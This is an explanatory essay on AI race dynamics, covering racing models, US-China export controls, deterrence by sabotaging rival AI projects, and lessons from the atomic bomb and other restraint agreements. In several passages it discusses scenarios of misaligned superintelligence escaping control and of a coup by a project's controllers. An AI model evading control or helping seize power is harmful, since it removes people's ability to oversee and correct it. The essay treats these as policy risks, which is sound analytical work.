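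These figures depend on assumptions and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that racing labs put half their compute into capability research. The ideal common rule cuts that share to 0.06%, almost halting capability research, while safety research continues and the labs keep acquiring chips. If the labs could accept no more than a year's delay, the best common rule would leave a 47% risk.

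In the baseline model, the risk is 53% when two labs race and 81% when four or five do. If only one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would if every lab adopted it.

Gan doesn't expect September's voluntary accord with the White House to slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each lab would still gain as much by going faster. Even if every lab raised the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing would fall only to 54%, partly because the labs would race harder. A common rule on speed, with the same share of compute used for safety, would reduce the risk to about 4%.

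Gan also finds that complete openness could slow a race as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain market share by hurrying. Scott Alexander's Dr. Good feared that a careless rival would use his discoveries to finish first. This can't happen in Gan's model, because all the labs advance together. But real labs publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals read what they publish, so Dr. Good's concern still applies to them.

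### Which beliefs decide the game?

All these models simplify who takes part in the race. A government isn't one person with one goal, and Roussel and colleagues note that a president facing an election may prefer a policy that is bad for the country in the long run. People outside the companies, who would also suffer in a catastrophe, usually have no say. Most of the models end when somebody wins or disaster strikes, but a real loser could still build its own superintelligence, perhaps less carefully.

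They also generally assume that holding back makes AI safer. That assumption may be wrong if nobody learns how to control superintelligence in the time gained, or if a less careful developer outside the agreement catches up. Mutual restraint would then be worth less than the 0.7 in the two-player example, and if it were worth less than 0.56, the developers in the top row would be right to race.

Whether the players are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends mainly on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad they think losing would be. Someone who expects a rival's victory to mean permanent subjection will accept much more risk than someone who expects to share the benefits. Each side's beliefs about the other also matter. Rendall and colleagues judge that China isn't yet determined to race. If they are right, an American government that assumes otherwise could provoke China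 into racing.

The models mostly give all the players the same estimate of the risk, but real developers and governments plainly disagree about it. Suppose one developer in the two-player example believes the low risks in the top row and the other believes the high risks in the rows below. The unworried developer races whatever its rival does. If *b* is 0.4, the worried one races too, even though it thinks there is a 60% chance of catastrophe, because holding back alone would be slightly worse. If *b* is 0.6, the worried one holds back and the unworried one builds superintelligence alone.

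## Is staying ahead of rivals a route to safety?

Someone who fears that a careless rival will build superintelligence may decide to build it first. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Somebody is going to build superintelligence, whatever any one country or company decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will have enormous power over everyone else.
3. A careful developer or a democratic country would use that power better than a careless or authoritarian one.
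4. A leader can slow down at the most dangerous stage and spend its lead on safety.

The first three premises give a country a reason to want to win. But winning does much less for safety without the fourth, because a leader that never slows down takes much the same risks as anyone else.

### Who makes this argument?

Leopold Aschenbrenner relies on all four premises. As Rendall and colleagues recount, he wanted the United States to "cash in" parts of its lead by doing extra work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) while AI was rapidly improving itself. He thought the United States could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

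The US government has said more about winning the AI race than about how it would use a lead. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the country would stay ahead of China. In November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

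A country can stay ahead in AI without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observed that the dominant view in American politics favoured a general technological advantage over China. A government with that goal can want its companies to sell the most chips and make the best medical AI without wanting anyone to build superintelligence.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that democracies should hold the lead. He imagines a data centre containing the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on making drones. A country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, while letting other countries join if they meet the group's standards. He wants America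 to lead, but he would also require independent tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The evidence that Chinese leaders are aiming at superintelligence is weak, although people usually defend the first premise by pointing to China. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China's public statements and behavior did not clearly suggest that it wanted to get there before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the policies that the story supports.

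In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many frontier models openly. Chinese companies still publish the weights of very capable models. It would be odd for China's government to allow this if it expected those models to determine who ruled the world. Imposing the restrictions on foreign access that it has reportedly considered would be a sign of change.

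Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. None of this rules out a secret decision to race, or a change of mind after an impressive American result.

A Chinese company could also build superintelligence for commercial reasons, so the first premise could be true even if China's government isn't racing to build it or seeking world domination. But the government's intentions matter a lot for what the United States should do. A government that isn't committed to racing has less reason to refuse a slowdown, so provoking it into a race would be a serious mistake.

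### How big is the American lead, and can export controls keep it?

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% as much computing capacity as the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

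At the rate methods improved between 2012 and 2023, a fourteenfold difference in compute is worth about two and a half years of progress. Yet the best open Chinese models trail the best released American ones by well under a year. Comparing two data centres doesn't show how much compute each country can put into one model, but Chinese developers are evidently making up for a shortage of chips somehow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest this may be because pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up, partly because followers can train their models on the answers of the leader's models.

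Having more chips than its rivals would still help the leader even if everyone had equally good models. A country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. Delaney therefore thinks China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it stole American weights.

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Amodei calls these export controls a major contributor to America's lead and wants Congress to tighten them. His company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit, but his argument is good regardless. Controls can lengthen the American lead without American companies speeding up, so someone who wants AI development to slow down can consistently support them.

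Chip controls have limits, though. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, but using Huawei's chips for it could free more of DeepSeek's other chips for training. If Chinese companies come to rely on Huawei, controls on Nvidia's chips will matter less, and controls on chip-making equipment will matter more.

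Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has also repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States itself isn't consistently racing. The loosening also means that anyone planning to use the American lead later can't count on its size.

### How much power would the first builder have?

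The second premise holds only if the leader is far ahead of everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 without having much advantage over one at level 29. If rivals can copy the leader's methods or steal its weights, the leader's advantage may never become large enough.

A country that leads in AI also has to turn that lead into better weapons. Even an excellent drone design is of little military use until somebody has built thousands of the drones. Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Delaney points out that a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even if an attack disabled most of its missiles, it might still have dozens of warheads for retaliation.

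The best reason to expect a decisive advantage is that self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into a huge gap in ability. Katzke and Futerman think such a sudden jump is by far the most likely way for one country to win. If progress were gradual, rivals would see defeat coming and could steal the technology or attack the project in time.

This is a problem for the plan to use the lead to work on safety, because a faster jump makes it harder to keep control. Methods that work on one system may fail on another that is a thousand times more capable, and the developers might have only weeks to find new methods.

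### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but they argue that racing would therefore be extremely dangerous. If China expected an American project to make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories before the work was finished.

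Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of war, but argue that none helps much. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its project, but this would be difficult because of its huge data centres, visible power use and thousands of suppliers. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to have a lead it could use for safety work.

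Spying doesn't solve the problem either. If China can steal the project's work, it can keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. The lead therefore has to be long enough for useful safety work without alarming a rival into going to war.

Such a lead may be possible, because governments don't understand superintelligence as well as this argument assumes. Rendall and colleagues think politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. They expect this would change if an AI were obviously improving itself very fast. But a president who didn't take superintelligence seriously would also be less likely to slow down an American project, not just less likely to start a war over a Chinese one.

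Even a successful American project could end in a coup by whoever controlled it. Katzke and Futerman think a race would make a coup more likely, because the project would have to work quickly and in secret, leaving the public little chance to decide how to constrain it.

They accept that a government might still rationally build superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. But if an agreement reduced that 20% chance to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

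The disagreement is largely about how good it would be for one country to win the race alone. In an illustrative table, Katzke and Futerman give each country 10 points if both hold back, but only 2 to a country that races while the other holds back. Someone who trusts the United States to control superintelligence and remain a democracy would give it many more than 2 points for winning. If they gave it more than 10, they would want the United States to race even if China held back.

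### Would a leader actually slow down?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as it is no more capable than its developers know how to handle. Developers can learn from tests that the next system will be too capable, but this helps only if they can stop. Racing makes stopping harder and leaves less time for safety research. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to work with each generation of systems.

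Supporters of racing can reply that safety research needs advanced models, both to study and to do some of the work. If so, going slower would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical problems. But keeping superintelligence away from people who would misuse it, or assuring China that the winner won't attack it, would also take laws and treaties, and lawmaking and diplomacy don't speed up in step with AI progress.

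So far, developers have used very little of their leads to be more cautious. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team that planned to build an AI to do alignment research. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, broke the promise. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but keeping a model private doesn't slow work on the next one. Anthropic also delayed part of a recent model's training, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, though on a small scale.

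The US government has done less. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. In early 2025 the administration targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. Rendall and colleagues say this meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people working on AI safety. Trump's September accord with six companies doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

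None of these cases involved a developer with both a comfortable lead and clear evidence that its next system would be uncontrollable. A leader might behave better if it had both. But it would have spent years telling its staff, investors or voters that losing would be a disaster, and it couldn't be sure how far behind its rivals were.

### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

If a country seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals might act before they knew whether it would slow down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a rival would disable the project before anyone had superintelligence, rather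 than wait to be attacked. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), by Hendrycks and Khoja, compares this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

They think frontier AI is easy to sabotage. Most labs have poor security, the chips depend on fragile supply chains, and the data centres are so large and hot that a country can't easily put them underground. A rival could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and use missiles only as a last resort, so both sides would have chances to negotiate along the way. The clearest red line would be fully autonomous AI research, with huge numbers of AIs building the next generation. If everyone expected sabotage at that point, nobody would gain much by racing towards it.

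Critics doubt that a rival could tell when a project had reached the point that would trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers often can't predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign government relying on spies would know even less. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country might spread its work over many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would make countries accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see.

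Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments could begin with ordinary spying and add inspections later. They also say that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of autonomous research and superintelligence. That would probably be long enough to notice something. But MIRI thinks the transition might go too fast for anyone to respond, in which case inspections would have to be in place before autonomous research began.

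The red line is also blurred, because companies are automating AI research gradually. Even if China would attack when AIs did all the research, it is unclear whether it would attack when they did 95%. A country could advance in steps that were each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair reply to critics who want a precise line, but a vague threat is less useful against a leading country that sincerely believes it is far from the line.

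Sabotage might also only delay AI development. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges and probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If somebody corrupts a model during training, its developers can go back to an earlier copy. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, had taken part in war games where the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it. He would draw the line much earlier, at making the chips or gathering them into large data centres, because these are easier to see and to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that sabotage would work for some years, until countries could agree on a more reliable system of checks.

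The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. In 2018 the US government declared it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer to risk American domination rather than provoke such a response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training an advanced system there. Such a strike becomes more likely as data centres get harder to hack, because missiles may then be the only option.

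Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging governments to warn each other and start with small attacks. They are right if rivals would attack anyway. But if China would otherwise have ignored an American project, persuading it that the project threatened its survival could cause the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

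Delaney later estimated how likely MAIM was to slow AI development, assuming the United States was ahead. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thought China was 60% likely to delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. He then gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which rests on one person's guesses but is too large for anyone planning an American lead to ignore.

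MAIM also conflicts with the usual advice about security. Delaney explains that someone who wanted MAIM to work would put data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and wouldn't aim for level 5 security, because rivals need to be able to see and disrupt the project. Someone who wanted America to win would strengthen the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Weaker security would also make it easier for China to steal the weights. That might make China less likely to attack, but it would remove the lead that the United States had hoped to use for safety work.

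## What does the atomic bomb teach about secrecy and racing?

Supporters of secrecy, racing and international control all cite the atomic bomb, and often the same events. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can help explain why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. Four possible differences matter most: how many people could build the technology, whether outsiders can see the materials, how much money it makes, and whether it endangers whoever builds it.

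### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, realised that each split might release more neutrons. These could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists in America, Britain and France to share their results privately so that Germany wouldn't learn of them.

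Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when he heard the idea. Szilard recalled in his "Reminiscences", in *The Intellectual Migration*, that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought he and Fermi were both trying to be cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming the worst.

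By March 1939, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay publishing the papers. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had done a similar experiment. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had written to Joliot in February, promising to send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French published.

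No one had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. Szilard's group proposed that physicists send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. British physicists supported the plan and a team in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers, but Joliot replied that he would publish now.

He believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted by a few refugees. If another team published first, his might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release also gave the false impression that the main result was already public. His doubts were like those of a hunter in a stag hunt who goes after a hare because he isn't sure the others will cooperate, although he also thought a bomb was many years away. In April his team published an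 estimate of the number of neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany then warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard kept trying to persuade physicists to withhold their results. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite, a form of carbon, could therefore be used in a reactor to slow neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he agreed after his department head asked too. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper on how to make the element now called plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb.

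That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what they could print. The government took no part. Breit told the editors that he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates, so the authors would still get credit.

Supporters of secrecy can point to the American decision not to publish a measurement of how much graphite absorbs neutrons. German scientists measured this incorrectly, gave up on graphite, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans apparently didn't notice. The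 British also rejected graphite until the Americans corrected them, so the secrecy may have misled an ally as well as an enemy.

The halt in publication was also a clue to the secret work. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His letter probably mattered less than this story suggests, because, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence had learned about the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Still, AI companies that stop publishing in some area may alert their rivals to its importance.

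Supporters of secrecy conclude from Joliot's refusal that scientists should have started keeping their results secret earlier. Supporters of racing conclude that somebody will always publish, so the only protection is to build the technology first. Szilard himself drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in August 1939. Supporters of international control think the pact failed because nobody could assure Joliot that the others would keep it.

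Keeping AI methods secret would be harder in some ways than keeping fission research secret. In 1939 only two groups, in Paris and at Columbia, were doing the key experiment, and one editor handled nearly all important American physics papers. Far more people now do AI research, and they face much stronger commercial pressure than Joliot did. A company also can't easily check whether its rivals are withholding their methods, just as physicists couldn't easily check whether others were withholding measurements.

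The Allies wanted the German reactor to fail, so they lost nothing by hiding the graphite figure from Germany. But if a rival's superintelligence could escape and harm everyone, hiding a way to control it would be dangerous. Szilard's example therefore supports secrecy about how to build powerful systems much more strongly than secrecy about how to make them safe.

### The race against a German bomb

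Many of the scientists who built the bomb did so because they feared Hitler would get one first. Otto Frisch, who helped start the British programme, later explained, "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious."

Germany started early, and by April 1942 its physicists had an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. But the physicists didn't press for a huge programme, and that year the government gave the work a lower priority because a bomb seemed unlikely to be ready in time for the war. The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years, got its top priority rating in September 1942, and spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years. So the United States began its all-out effort only after Germany had decided against one.

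The Allies didn't know this, and Ord is puzzled that they spied so little on the German programme. After the Normandy landings the United States sent investigators with its troops, and by the end of 1944 they had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. Work continued at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team there, left because his reason for joining no longer applied. He later wrote that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and others because they were worried about their careers.

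Critics of an AI race take this as a warning that the United States could now be racing a Chinese project that doesn't exist. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord still thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Germany had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb. But it didn't have enough outstanding scientists, partly because the Nazis had driven so many away.

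Ord accepts that the American effort slightly sped up the German one. Even a rumour may have had this effect. Werner Heisenberg, a leading German physicist, later said that his government became interested when it heard that the American military was funding atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* notes that the United States hadn't yet allocated money to build a bomb at the time.

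Starting the race is easier to defend than running it for years with so little effort to find out what Germany was doing. Checking on a rival is easier today in one respect, because governments can see its largest data centres. But a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a superintelligence, and governments cannot tell what a rival intends from either.

The project's continuation is also evidence about whether a leader would slow down once it was safely ahead. By 1945 the United States had spent almost $2 billion on the bomb. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. The test is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan. But a government project with no customers should have been easier to stop than a group of AI companies with investors and large revenues.

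The scientists building the bomb once considered stopping for safety reasons. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project, recalled thinking it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this. The scientists did more calculations, decided it couldn't happen, and carried on.

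Supporters of racing can point out that even in wartime, the scientists took seriously the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and checked whether it could. Ord is glad they checked, but notes that secrecy prevented outside review and that the scientists had a strong motive to reach the convenient answer. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory miscalculated the power of a hydrogen bomb, which exploded with three times the expected force. Misalignment is harder to rule out than ignition of the atmosphere, because nobody knows of a calculation that could show it won't happen.

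### The spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project had the kind of security that people now propose for a single American AI project, including a remote site and wartime censorship. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had joined the British programme in 1941 and gone to Los Alamos in 1944, still gave the Soviet Union a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. This type of bomb uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates.

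Fuchs was one of several spies. John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research in September 1941, around the time American scientists saw it. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also passed on secrets from Los Alamos. By one Soviet estimate, the material came to 10,000 typewritten pages. The spies were mostly trying to help a wartime ally rather than make money, and Soviet recruiters found it more effective to appeal to the good of the world. Background checks that look for debts or greed could therefore miss an AI researcher who leaks out of conviction.

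The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Most American intelligence officials and military planners were surprised, even though Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years.

Some of the most useful information leaked without spies. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, so a government could spend heavily on one without fearing that the money would be wasted. Days later the United States published an official account of the project, partly to make clear what scientists could and couldn't discuss. The second version left out a sentence from the first about a problem that can shut down a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two and learned that the problem was important.

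Ord concludes that AI safety work can't wait until the last moment. Even with security as good as Los Alamos had, he expects key ideas to leak two months to two years after a breakthrough, which would leave the leading project little time to use its advantage. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to slow down near the end.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that four years was a long lead. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, so perfect secrecy might have given America five or six. Even a much shorter lead could be valuable in AI. But secrecy wasn't the main reason the Soviet bomb took four years. Scientific work made up 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, and most of the money went to building and running enormous plants. The Soviet Union had the designs but still had to find uranium and build its own plants.

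Someone who stole only an AI company's methods would be in a similar position, because they would still have to train a model, but someone who stole the weights would have the finished product. In this respect secrecy matters more for AI than it did for the bomb, and a leak would do more damage. Selling access to a model also lets rivals learn from it, as the American agencies' warning about distillation shows, whereas nobody could buy access to an atomic bomb.

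Secrecy also harmed the American project. Lyman Briggs, who ran the first government committee on uranium, filed away Britain's main report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. In 1945 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the Japanese a fully informed chance to surrender. The petition had to go through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

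The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and to negotiate joint control. He persuaded Roosevelt in 1944, but Churchill refused. In hindsight, the Allies would have lost little by telling Stalin, since his spies had already told him about the project. Supporters of international control can therefore argue that secrecy mostly hid the project from the people who might have debated it. But Churchill didn't know how much had leaked, and Stalin might have accepted the information and kept building a bomb.

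### The plan for international control

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, proposed giving the bomb to the United Nations. Robert Oppenheimer, the former scientific head of Los Alamos, led the group that worked out the details.

The committee didn't think inspections alone would be enough, because a country with its own uranium plants could switch to making bombs. It proposed a new Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and refinery and carry out all dangerous research. Countries could run ordinary power stations, using fuel that the authority had treated to make it unusable in weapons, which the committee wrongly believed was possible. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no single country would have them all if the system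 collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* how Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, changed the plan. He left mining and refining to private companies and added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union would also have to allow a survey of its uranium before the United States gave up anything important, so the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then back out.

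Five days after Baruch presented his plan in June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed an opposing plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, effectively defeating it. Together, the two superpowers had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

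Historians and campaigners disagree about why the plan failed. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. If so, a fairer offer might have worked, and an AI agreement shouldn't make one country's lead permanent. ControlAI, which campaigns for AI controls, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty in *Cold War to Code War*. A fairer offer wouldn't remove that reluctance. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that agreements with dictatorships are especially hard, and that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

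Zaidi and Dafoe think the obstacles to the plan for international control were more than enough to defeat it. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946 American officials had lost hope, and both sides were negotiating for propaganda purposes. Both kept working on bombs throughout. Stalin never received a sincere offer on the original terms, so we can't know whether he would have accepted one. That makes the failure weak evidence that international control can't work, though it does show that a chance for agreement can pass quickly.

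A supporter of racing would say that America was right not to disarm while the Soviet programme continued. A supporter of secrecy would add that joint control meant teaching a rival how to build the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe are more interested in what politicians were willing to consider. They point out that joint control, despite being so radical, became the basis of official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. They attribute this to a spectacular new technology and a widespread feeling that ordinary politics had failed.

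A similar authority for AI would have to control chips instead of uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, but only a few companies can make the best ones. By the end of the war, Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but that control couldn't last because low-grade ore is common. Hatz notes that released model weights have no nuclear equivalent. An authority couldn't recover a file that thousands of people had copied.

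It would also take over a much more valuable industry. In 1946 nuclear power was still a hope, whereas more than a billion people already use AI. More parties would have to agree, too, because private companies in several countries build the models. But no country has a monopoly on advanced AI as the United States did on the bomb, so no country would have to give up as much as America would have in 1946.

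The biggest difference between the bomb and superintelligence could be that superintelligence might endanger the government that builds it. In 1946 each government wanted the bomb for itself and feared it mainly in the other's hands. A government that expected to lose control of its own superintelligence would have a reason Truman and Stalin lacked to accept limits. But everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, while warnings about misaligned superintelligence still rely on arguments about systems that nobody has built.

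## Have countries held back a powerful technology before?

The Baruch Plan failed, but governments and scientists have since agreed to limit nuclear tests, germ weapons, genetic engineering and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. People who want to slow AI often cite these agreements as proof that restraint is possible, but the results varied a lot. Scientists kept the genetic engineering moratorium for seven months and then ended it on purpose, while the Soviet Union secretly broke the germ weapons treaty for well over a decade.

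### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put this combined, or "recombinant", DNA back into the bacterium. Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, worried that it might be dangerous. But in 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms, so one laboratory's restraint no longer made much difference.

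In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to voluntarily stop three types of recombinant DNA experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and recommended resuming the research under safety guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few altogether. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of America's medical research, made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. The rules loosened over the years because the danger turned out to be close to non-existent.

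Some of the most respected scientists in the field led the effort, and they feared that the government would regulate them if they did nothing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists both among the factors that make such efforts more likely, along with a small field and support from gatekeepers such as journals. The paper found only six cases at all similar to AI.

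The moratorium also required little sacrifice, since it delayed some promising experiments by only a few months. Even so, at an earlier meeting at Asilomar, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Grace doesn't think the episode tells us much about whether scientists could have stopped the whole field indefinitely, because that would have been a far greater sacrifice.

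She also questions how much the guidelines would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and better precautions halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions halve the number of stomach aches, but if the first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay that by about a month.

### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

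The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. The treaty has no verification system, partly because weapons programmes are hard to identify. A laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons.

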